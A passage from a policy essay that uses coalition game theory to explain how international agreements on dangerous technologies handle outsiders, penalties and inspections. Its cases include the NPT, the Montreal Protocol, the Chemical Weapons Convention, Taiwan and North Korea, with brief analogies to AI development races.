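A permanent division between members and outsiders also causes resentment. Thakur, Boulden and Weiss (2008) conclude that the NPT has outlived its usefulness and created a form of "nuclear apartheid". The nuclear powers promised in the treaty to pursue disarmament negotiations, and Verdier notes that their failure to keep that promise has caused disputes at every review conference. Yet almost every state remains a party, so resentment has weakened the treaty's legitimacy more than it has reduced its membership.

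Excluding a capable state can also lead it to build the technology itself. British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 the United States passed a law that stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. A few months later, the British government decided to build its own bomb. It had other motives, including prestige and doubts about American protection, but the law ruled out a joint programme. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear information with it again.

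## Actors that cannot join

Congress ended Britain's exclusion from American nuclear secrets by changing a law. Actors that cannot join an agreement often face obstacles that are harder to remove than that legal barrier.

### What keeps them out

Some actors lack legal recognition. Most treaties are open only to states, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one.

Others can sign but cannot make a credible promise. A government that has lost territory to rebels cannot open the laboratories there to inspectors, and a president facing an election cannot guarantee what a successor will do. A state might also be willing to prove that it isn't training a dangerous AI model but unable to do so without revealing military secrets. The other members then have to plan as if it had never signed.

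A treaty's rules can also set a condition that an actor cannot meet, as the NPT does for states that built nuclear weapons too late.

Finally, some actors have no government to sign for them. A state can make promises on behalf of the companies on its territory and punish those that break them, but nobody can do this for a scattered online community or an armed group that no state controls. A state can also struggle to bind private groups on its own territory. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Every government that knew the mechanism had kept it secret, but the magazine published it because its staff thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The American government went to court to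 stop publication, but gave up after others published similar material.

### When only some coalitions are possible

The models so far mostly let any group of actors form a coalition. The economist Roger Myerson dropped this assumption in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). He draws a link between any two actors that can deal with each other directly. A group can act as one only if links among its members connect them all, though some may be connected only through others. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review, gives his rule for groups that are not connected. Such a group is worth only the sum of its connected parts:

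*v*_G(*S*) = Σ *v*(*T*), summed over the connected parts *T* of *S*

Here *v*(*T*) is what *T* could achieve if all its members could deal with one another freely.

In the earlier example of three actors, a pair that holds back gains 4 in total, all three together gain 24, and an actor alone gains nothing. If A and C do not recognise each other but both deal with B, A and C gain 0 as a pair instead of 4. The grand coalition is still possible, but only through B.

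Myerson divides the total using the Shapley value, which gives each actor what it adds when the actors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. With all three links, each actor gets 8. Without the link between A and C, B gets 9.33 and the other two get 7.33 each, because when A and C join first, they achieve nothing until B arrives and adds the whole 24.

This is the only division in which each connected group shares out everything it produces and any two linked actors gain equally from their link. If A and B lost their link, A would get 0 and B would get 2, so each would lose 7.33.

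If A is Taiwan and C is China, B could be a state or an agency that deals with both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the United States fill this role in the nuclear inspections of Taiwan. But C can threaten to walk out if B deals with A, so B may not be free to keep both links. Missing links can also come from disagreement. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026) applies the idea to political parties, whose policies determine which of them can work together.

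Myerson's formula leaves out externalities, so it gives A nothing when A is cut off. In the original example, however, A would get 12 if B and C held back without it, so an actor that cannot join may still do quite well outside.

### Restraint with a permanent outsider

When some actors can never join, the others have to decide whether restraint is still worthwhile. Suppose two actors in the ten-actor example can never join. If the other eight hold back, each still gets 14, compared with 20 if all ten did. Restraint is worthwhile if at least four actors hold back, so it would stop being worthwhile only if seven or more were shut out. As before, the eight-member coalition is stable if its members look ahead.

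The answer can change if one outsider alone can cause the catastrophe. Suppose each of the eight members would gain 24 from avoiding the catastrophe for good, but an outsider will cause it anyway in five years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the five-year delay is worth only 5.2 to each member, less than the 10 each gives up through restraint. The delay would have to last about eleven years to be worth 10, even if the amount given up didn't grow with time.

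But members can use the delay to make the technology safe or find a way to bring the outsider in. If they have a 10 percent chance of doing either each year, they have a 41 percent chance of succeeding within five years. Restraint is then worth 12.9 on average, so the members should choose restraint.

Many races probably fall between these cases, as in Gan's model, where restraint by two of the three labs removes much but not all of the risk.

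### The chance that someone acts

An outsider may do harm without wanting to win or to free-ride. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider *N* actors that can each take a step affecting everyone, such as releasing particles to cool the planet. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each judges the value of the step with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

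*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This is called the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the more actors there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be. The table gives *P* for two harmful steps, assuming the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 2 actors | 4 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
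|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 21% | 37% |

Suppose eight of the ten actors form a coalition and follow the average of their estimates. At a true value of −1, the coalition would go ahead by mistake only 0.2 percent of the time. The total risk falls from 82 to 29 percent, nearly all of it from the two outsiders. Real actors read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent and the risk rises more slowly as their number grows. A private reward for acting would increase the risk.

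Actors can correct for the curse without joining anything. Each can ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where steps are as likely to be good as bad, a single actor should go ahead if its estimate of a step's value is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four. An excluded actor could follow this rule too, but it would need to know roughly how many others could act and to care about them.

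*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't support their case against acting alone. Societies have often gained from people who ignored a consensus. That is a good reason not to apply a rule against acting alone to every controversial publication, but a weaker one where a single mistake could be permanent.

### Taiwan and the ozone treaty

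Taiwan belongs to some international bodies under other names. ISDP (2024), a Swedish research institute, notes that Taiwan is a "fishing entity" in a tuna commission and a "separate customs territory" in the World Trade Organization. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had no such category for Taiwan.

The protocol bans trade in these chemicals with "any State not party". Taiwan's electronics industry used large amounts of them, so it mattered whether this phrase included Taiwan. Internal British papers record the argument. The European Commission considered Taiwan a non-party and therefore subject to the ban. Jill Barrett, a legal adviser at the Foreign Office, warned in *Montreal Protocol* (1993) that this could create an "unliftable ban", since Taiwan could not end it by joining.

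The American State Department took the phrase "State not party" literally. If Taiwan was not a state, the phrase could not apply to it, and trade could continue. Britain came to favour this reading, which protected Hong Kong's trade and British-owned factories in Taiwan. But as Sue Hogwood of the Foreign Office admitted, it also removed the parties' leverage over Taiwan.

The ten-actor example shows why neither reading gives an outsider a reason to comply. With eight members holding back, an outsider gets 24 if it carries on as before and 17 if it holds back too. A trade ban would then reduce its payoff by 8.

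| Trade rule | Outsider carries on | Outsider holds back |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24 | 17 |
| Ban that only membership can lift | 16 | 9 |
| Ban that ends when the outsider complies | 16 | 17 |

The protocol contained a rule of the third kind, which let parties trade with a non-party if it had reported its data and their meeting found that it complied fully. But this exemption also referred to a "State", so under the literal reading that kept Taiwan outside the ban, Taiwan could not qualify for the exemption either.

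British diplomats looked for a way around this at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a letter to Britain's mission in Brussels, they explored a formal decision by the parties and an informal understanding about the trade article. Then Taiwan raised the issue in a public statement, which ended any hope that China would agree. A two-thirds vote could have settled the matter without China, but Hogwood (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, thought this unlikely because the parties didn't want to risk China carrying out its threat to withdraw.

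Taiwan complied anyway. It set up a special unit in 1989, banned imports of halons in 1994 and stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1996. Its officials attended the protocol's meetings as representatives of an industrial research institute. By 1990 Taiwan had cut its use of CFCs by about a third from the 1986 level, while South Korea's had more than doubled. Taiwan's government was openly worried about its exports, and the unsettled legal question may also have encouraged it to comply, since it could not rule out that the ban would apply to Taiwan.

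### Taiwan and the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to chemical plants. Its Schedule 2 lists chemicals that have industrial uses but could also help make weapons. Since April 29, 2000, members may not sell these chemicals to non-members. In *Controls on Trade in Chemicals*, a note from a Taipei law firm, Chou and Liu expected shortages in industries from plastics to pharmaceuticals and warned that some companies might have to move abroad.

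Chou and Liu, in *Taiwan Considers Action to Lessen Impact on Industry of Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe the Taiwanese government's plans. The government would seek to join the convention or ask members to treat Taiwan as one of them. It would also allow companies to import chemicals covered by the convention through China, and encourage them to use weaker mixtures and find suppliers in other non-member states.

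By 2007, China had become the only acknowledged source of Taiwan's Schedule 2 imports, according to *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial American embassy. China called the shipments "internal transfers" rather than exports, so in its view the ban didn't apply. Chinese suppliers needed only a certificate from a private industry association in Taiwan, and no outside inspector checked where the chemicals went. The American diplomats saw no sign of a weapons programme, but they worried about the lack of inspections and about China's power to cut off supplies to Taiwan's chip industry.

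China said it was open to a practical solution, but wanted Taiwan to accept the "one China" principle first. The American diplomats concluded that China benefited from the situation and had little incentive to change it. They were judging a rival, but their conclusion fits the facts in the cable. The trade ban had given business to China, the member blocking Taiwan's entry.

The diplomats proposed that Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States inspect Taiwan's plants and replace China as its supplier. Taiwanese officials liked the idea but said it needed approval at the highest level. They ruled out inspections by Chinese officials. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that Hong Kong and Macao take part in the convention by sending their declarations through Beijing. Taiwan could hardly do the same without conceding the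 dispute over its status.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, qualifies. India first tested in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. All three are holdouts in the sense that they could join as non-nuclear states if they disarmed, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991, but under the current treaty they cannot join and keep their weapons. Changing the date would require the agreement of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's governing board.

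The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred major nuclear sales to any state, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India, which allowed nuclear trade with India without changing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones, agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to IAEA inspectors, and promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to control its exports. Its military plants remained closed to inspectors.

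Supporters argued that India was never going to disarm, so the choice was between more inspections and fewer. Critics replied that India had received one of the main rewards of membership without giving up its weapons, and that imported fuel would let it use more of its own uranium for bombs.

Verdier's model of the NPT helps to show what the waiver might do to other states' incentives. As before, a state joins if the reward *a* is at least *z* − *c* − *d*, its net gain from arming outside the treaty. Suppose it also has a probability *h* of receiving a benefit *w* outside the treaty. It then joins only if

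*a* − *hw* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

If *a* is 6, *w* is 4 and the right-hand side is 5, the state joins if it thinks its chance of a waiver is 25 percent or less. So the damage depends on how many other states think they could get the same deal. Few had as much to offer the United States as India did. No member left the NPT in the decade after the waiver, which is some evidence that the critics overstated the danger, although states have many other reasons to stay.

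The waiver had a clearer effect on Pakistan, which asked for a similar deal and was turned down. From 2009, Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons, citing India's new access to foreign fuel as a reason. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, despite objections that this broke the rules of the suppliers' group. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China insisted that new members belong to the NPT.

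### Substitutes for membership

An outsider can make a parallel commitment, a promise to follow a treaty's rules without joining it. Taiwan has written some treaty rules into its own law. WTO records list a Taiwanese import ban based on a 2007 regulation for chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A public declaration may also be binding. The Taipei Times (2016) suggests that Taiwan could bind itself to climate targets this way, citing a 1974 case about French nuclear tests in which the International Court of Justice recognised that unilateral declarations can create legal obligations. However, a court might hesitate to apply a precedent about a state to Taiwan, and a declaration doesn't give anyone a right to check compliance.

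Observer status lets an outsider attend meetings and speak, usually without a vote. SKNIS's *Combating Climate Change* (2018) includes Taiwan's request to take part in the United Nations climate convention as a non-member government observer. Taiwan was still trying to join the convention in January 2026, when the United States decided to leave, Focus Taiwan reported. Observers can learn what members plan and explain their own position, but they take on no obligations.

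Bilateral safeguards provide the missing inspections. India has an agreement with the IAEA, and Taiwan has the three-way arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. Such agreements can be as strict as a treaty, but they depend on relations among a few parties. The intermediary can also ask for something in return, as B can in the three-actor example.

Members can also treat a compliant non-party as a party. During the ozone dispute, Ian Fletcher of the British trade department argued that world trade rules would let governments restrict trade with Taiwan if its policy on CFCs fell short of the protocol's requirements. The restrictions would depend on Taiwan's policy rather than its legal status. Individual governments can also make exceptions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describes an American licensing rule for technology to make four chemicals,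 which applied to all non-members of the Chemical Weapons Convention except Israel and Taiwan.

If outsiders get the same benefits as members, states that could join may see no reason to do so. Members can limit this risk by extending the benefits only to outsiders that have no way to join. This is easier to justify for Taiwan than for a state that could join by disarming.

None of these substitutes works for a group without a government, because nobody can accept obligations on its behalf or let inspectors in. Members can try to control what the group needs, such as nuclear material or advanced chips, but that requires every state that supplies those things to cooperate.

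## Penalties for staying outside

Members of a coalition can push a holdout to join by making it less comfortable outside. They can tax or ban its exports, withhold something it needs (reactor fuel, say, or advanced AI chips), freeze its money abroad, or attack it. Each of these subtracts a penalty *P* from its outside payoff, so the holdout joins if

*M*ᵢ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) ≥ *O*ᵢ(*S*) − *P*

If no higher authority can enforce the penalty, its size depends on how many members impose it and whether they are willing to go through with it.

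### When joining starts to pay

In the ten-actor example, an outsider that joins a working agreement loses 7 on balance. A fixed penalty of 7 for staying out cancels this loss, and an outsider that breaks even will join. If each member takes 1 from each outsider, for example by taxing its exports, an outsider that faces *k* members loses *k*.

| Members so far | Outsider joins | Stays out, no penalty | Stays out, fixed penalty of 7 | Stays out, each member takes 1 |
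|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | 20 | 18 |

When the coalition has four members, an outsider gets 8 by staying out and 5 by joining, so the coalition stays at four. When it has seven, an outsider breaks even and joins. The next outsider gains 1 by joining, and the last gains 2. Once all ten are in, a member who left would get 18 instead of 20, so the grand coalition is stable even if the other nine would carry on without that member.

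Each new member adds to the penalty on those still outside, which makes the next entry more likely. This is called tipping. Below the tipping point, the coalition shrinks instead. In a coalition of six, for example, a member gets 8 but would get 10 by leaving, and after it left, another would follow. The same actors under the same rules can therefore end up with a coalition of four or of ten, depending on how many members it starts with.

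A coalition that starts with seven members is precarious, because until an eighth actor joins, a member could gain 1 by leaving. Founders who cannot assemble seven or eight actors would have to penalise outsiders more heavily. Four members could get everyone to join if each took 1.75 from each outsider instead of 1.

As in the three-actor example, an outsider that hopes to win the race needs a larger penalty. With a hoped-for gain of 3, the penalty has to reach 10, but nine members can impose only 9. Withholding an input can work better here because it lowers the outsider's chance of winning. If that chance falls by half, the hoped-for gain falls to 1.5, and a penalty of 8.5 is enough.

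### Bans and tariffs

In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) found that a credible threat to restrict trade may be enough to sustain full cooperation. The threat has to come with a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement binds no one until enough states have joined. The clause coordinates governments that might otherwise wait for one another. In the ten-actor example, it would let the actors go straight to ten members instead of getting stuck at four. No state restricts trade in Barrett's equilibrium because every state joins.

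The economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries in a club would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejected the more common idea of taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

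A small tariff can also benefit the country that imposes it. A large importer that buys less lowers the price foreign sellers can charge, and up to a point it gains more from the lower price than it loses from the reduced trade. Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Without tariffs, it would lose $1.2 billion a year as a member and gain $7.0 billion as an outsider. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion as a member, mostly from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and lose $8.6 billion as an outsider.

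Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and looked for stable clubs at four carbon prices and at tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. No region joined without a tariff. When he started from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and gave them no way to penalise outsiders, the agreement collapsed in every simulation.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if everyone joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
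| $12.50 | 9% | Everyone joins at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Everyone joins at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | More than 90% of the possible gain at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

When the target carbon price is $100 a ton, most regions would rather pay a medium tariff than cut their emissions. That leaves few members to impose the tariff, which makes staying out even cheaper, and the average carbon price worldwide ends up lower than with a $50 target. A large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would set its own carbon price at $2.50 a ton if each ton does $25 of global damage, and at $10 if each ton does $100. The gap between that price and the club's target is four times as large in the second case, and closing it costs much more than four times as much, but the tariff costs the country no more than before.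 Similarly, a penalty large enough to get states to accept modest limits on a technology may be too small to get them to stop developing it.

The model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which matter more for dangerous technologies than for most trade disputes. Nordhaus suggests that a threshold would make membership less predictable, since many different groups of countries could keep the world from crossing it. A club might then survive one member leaving but not several members changing places.

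### When outsiders hit back

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because governments would first amend trade law to forbid it. Under that assumption, the United States would gain $23 billion a year by founding a climate club alone with a 2 percent tariff, so a club would not need a minimum number of members before membership was worthwhile.

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane*, let outsiders answer with equal tariffs. With the same tariff and a carbon price of $25, a club of one then costs the United States roughly $10 billion a year, or China roughly $30 billion. For *N* identical countries, they show that tariffs met by retaliation strengthen a coalition only if it has more than

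(*N* + 1)/2

members. Smaller coalitions become weaker than they would have been without any tariffs.

This rule gives 5.5 for the ten-actor example. Suppose each outsider retaliates by taking 1 from each member. The members of a four-actor coalition then get −4 each instead of 2, and they would do better to drop their tariffs or dissolve the agreement. The tipping point also rises from seven members to eight.

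In Hagen and Schneider's simulations of 15 regions, the smallest coalition that could survive a tariff war had well over half of world economic output. In most of their scenarios, a coalition that was stable without tariffs would collapse if it introduced them. In their summary of the later, published version, they call both Europe and the United States indispensable members.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, are more optimistic, even though outsiders also retaliate in their model. A core of countries first imposes the tariffs that serve its members best, and every other country then decides whether to join. If the European Union and the United States form the core, everyone joins at carbon prices of up to $53 a ton, and global emissions fall by 18.6 percent. Adding China to the core raises the maximum price to $89 and the reduction to 28.0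 percent. But the model assumes the core already exists, so it doesn't explain how to get the largest economies to form one, which is the hard part in Hagen and Schneider's analysis.

The largest economies are the hardest to coerce if they stay out. Hagen and Schneider cite a finding by Böhringer and Rutherford that even a trade war could not have forced the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, because the country has too much power over world markets. A dominant supplier is similarly hard to coerce. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals that American factories needed, and both governments partly backed down.

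Outsiders can also trade with one another. Suppose trade with each fellow outsider makes up for half the loss that one member imposes. With seven members, an outsider has two others to trade with and loses 6 instead of 7, so it stays out. With eight members, it loses 7.5 and joins. Outsiders have fewer trading partners as the coalition grows, which makes tipping sharper but harder to start.

Some countries may not be worth bringing in with penalties. Bourany (2024) finds that even with a 50 percent tariff on outsiders, the best climate club leaves out several producers of fossil fuels. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) reports that the threat of a complete embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differ.

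Members also have to believe that a penalty will work before they accept a loss to impose it. Suppose nine actors have joined, and penalising the last one lowers each member's payoff from 17 to 16.5 while the penalty lasts. If the outsider gives in, each member gets 20. If it never gives in, they lose 0.5 each and gain nothing, so an outsider has good reason to look stubborn. Members may also come to need the outsider for something else. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998, then lifted most of them in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

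Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack legitimacy as well as credibility. One answer is to match the penalty to the harm. In Nordhaus's model, a 2 percent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out, while its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to other countries. Another answer is to vary the penalty by country. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) suggests that tariffs could be lower for developing countries with low emissions, but offers the largest emitters no such concession.

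### Two treaties with trade rules

The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both restrict trade with non-members. The United Nations Environment Programme publishes the Montreal Protocol's original trade rules in *Article 4* and also publishes the amended rules, which extended the import ban to newly controlled chemicals.

| Treaty | What members must not do with non-members | From |
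|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Import the main CFCs and halons | January 1, 1990 |
| Montreal Protocol | Export them | January 1, 1993 |
| Montreal Protocol | Import listed products that contain them, such as refrigerators | 1993 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents | April 29, 1997 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trade in Schedule 2 chemicals | April 29, 2000 |

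The ozone treaty's trade ban was credible because it cost members little. They had already agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and companies that made substitutes stood to gain. Membership was also above any plausible tipping point when the protocol took effect in 1989, with members accounting for about four fifths of world consumption of the chemicals.

China joined in 1991, and South Korea and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The members used the threat again when they added chemicals to the treaty. According to a British official note from the Global Atmosphere Division, a party that failed to ratify the first major amendment or report its data by a deadline in 1993 would count as a non-party for the new chemicals and face a trade ban on them.

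Countries had reasons to join besides the bans. In 1990, before China and India joined, the members created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Substitutes were also becoming cheaper, and governments were worried about skin cancer. South Korea is better evidence that the bans worked, because it exported large amounts of electronics and took no money from the fund. Taiwan, which could not join, also complied. According to Duncan Brack's study of the trade rules, the negotiators later disagreed about what the rules were for. Some thought the main aim was to bring states in, while others cared more about stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

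For chemical weapons, the threat of a trade ban seems to have had most of its effect before the main ban, on Schedule 2 chemicals, began. The convention had 87 members when it took effect in April 1997. The United States had ratified it only days earlier, after its chemical industry warned the Senate that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. Russia, Iran and Pakistan joined later that year, well before the Schedule 2 ban. They also had other reasons to join. Iran had suffered Iraqi gas attacks in the 1980s, and Russia was short of money to destroy its huge stockpile and wanted foreign help.

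The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Military rivalries influence the first three countries' decisions and matter more to them than losing access to some industrial chemicals.

Syria stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, when its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined under a plan that Russia and the United States arranged, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of the weapons it declared. The threat of force got Syria to join and give up most of its stockpile, but Syria had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. Verdier's model of the NPT, in which reluctant members are the most tempted to cheat, fits this case well.

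### North Korea leaves

Penalties for staying outside also have to deter members from leaving. The NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it says extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and sets no penalty for withdrawing.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

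That deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it said it was leaving the treaty. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993. Other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was legal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

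The United Nations Security Council imposed its first major sanctions only after that test. By 2017 it had banned North Korea's coal and textile exports and limited the country's oil imports. These penalties were much heavier than a tariff, but they came too late to prevent the bomb, which North Korea's government thought essential to its survival. Enforcement also depended on China, which handled most of North Korea's trade and did not want its neighbour to collapse. Russia later began buying North Korean shells, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

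The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, so a strike risked a war that could have killed very large numbers of people. Once North Korea had nuclear weapons, an attack became even more dangerous. A coalition that wants to deter members from leaving a treaty on a dangerous technology therefore has to act between a member's notice of withdrawal and its first success with the technology. That period lasted more than three years for North Korea, but it might be much shorter for a company or state that left an agreement with a nearly finished AI system.

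No other state has followed North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The remaining members had not relied on North Korea's restraint alone, and most of them had not wanted nuclear weapons anyway.

### Sanctions and air strikes

| Target | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Iraq built a larger programme in secret |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | United Nations embargo, inspections, limited strikes | Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003 |
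| Libya, to 2003 | American and United Nations sanctions | Libya gave up its programme in a negotiated deal |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Iran, 2006–2015 | United Nations, American and European sanctions | Iran accepted limits and inspections in 2015 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

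Sanctions worked best when the target believed that giving in would end them, because a penalty that continues regardless gives the target no reason to comply. Iran accepted tight limits on its uranium in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions while Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

This record of sanctions and strikes probably makes penalties look weaker than they are. It leaves out threats that worked, like the one that stopped South Korea from buying a plutonium plant, and most of the governments in it had already decided to endure the penalty.

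Air strikes seem most useful against a programme that depends on one site or one foreign supplier, because they can destroy buildings more easily than knowledge or motives. The 1981 raid on Iraq destroyed a reactor that inspectors had been visiting, and Iraq responded by putting many more people to work on enriching uranium where inspectors would not look. Syria, by contrast, had relied on North Korean help and could not easily replace its reactor.

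When the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites began in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. That is close to weapons grade and enough for several bombs if enriched further. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium, and the dispute continued. The United Nations restored its sanctions in September 2025, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger war.

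### Inspectors and spies

Threats can also make it harder for a state to prove that it is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the other side can use the information to attack, and that these requirements can conflict.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps to a deal if

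*S*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*

The deal is worth *S* to the state, which loses that value if it is found out. In each period, a secret effort costs *k* and produces the weapon with probability *λ*. Success brings a gain of *G* but also reveals the cheating. If the effort has not yet succeeded, inspectors detect it with probability *τ*.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If *λ* is 10 percent, inspectors need at least a 33 percent chance of detecting the effort. If the state is more skilled and *λ* is 20 percent, they need at least 88 percent. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of detection would reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible only with the less skilled state.

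Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In their model, arms control therefore fails because inspectors might also discover other secrets.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had no banned weapons left by the 2003 invasion, but it had obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear was reasonable, since the United States was trying to organise a coup and American officials later acknowledged that spies had worked in the inspection teams. The obstruction then helped convince the United States that Iraq was hiding weapons.

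The same problem limited what other rivals could agree on. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

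The choice of what to limit can ease the conflict. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning that material into bombs might require searches of many military bases. Technologies with both civilian and military uses are often harder to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is especially difficult when inspectors cannot easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, because they then have to inspect so much so closely.

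Politics can also change how much a state fears being watched. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

Threatening to bomb states that refuse inspection gives them a reason to comply, but it also makes the location of every laboratory more useful to an attacker. Coalition members could reduce this danger by sending inspectors from countries that would take no part in a strike, and by keeping the inspectors' findings from military planners. The inspected state would still have to believe that they had done both.

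## Payments, shared technology and guarantees for joining

Coalition members can reward a holdout for joining by paying it, sharing technology with it or promising to defend it. Economists call such a benefit a side payment. It raises what the holdout gets inside the coalition, whereas a threat lowers what it gets outside. A side payment also doesn't make the location of a state's laboratories more useful to an attacker.

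### When payments are enough

Suppose the members of a coalition may divide their joint gains however they like. Each will stay only if its share is at least what it would get by leaving alone. Some division can satisfy all of them only if

*V*(*S*) ≥ Σ *O*ᵢ(*S* ∖ {*i*}), summed over every member *i* of *S*

Here *V*(*S*) is the members' total payoff, and the right-hand side adds up their claims. A coalition that passes this test is potentially internally stable. An equal split might still break it up, but the right payments would hold it together. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2006) developed a general framework for such payments in *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*. Among the coalitions that pass the test, the sharing scheme of Eyckmans and Finus (2009) stabilises the one with the highest total payoff for the world.

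The ten-actor example fails the test at every size above four:

| Members | Members' total | Sum of their claims | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | None |
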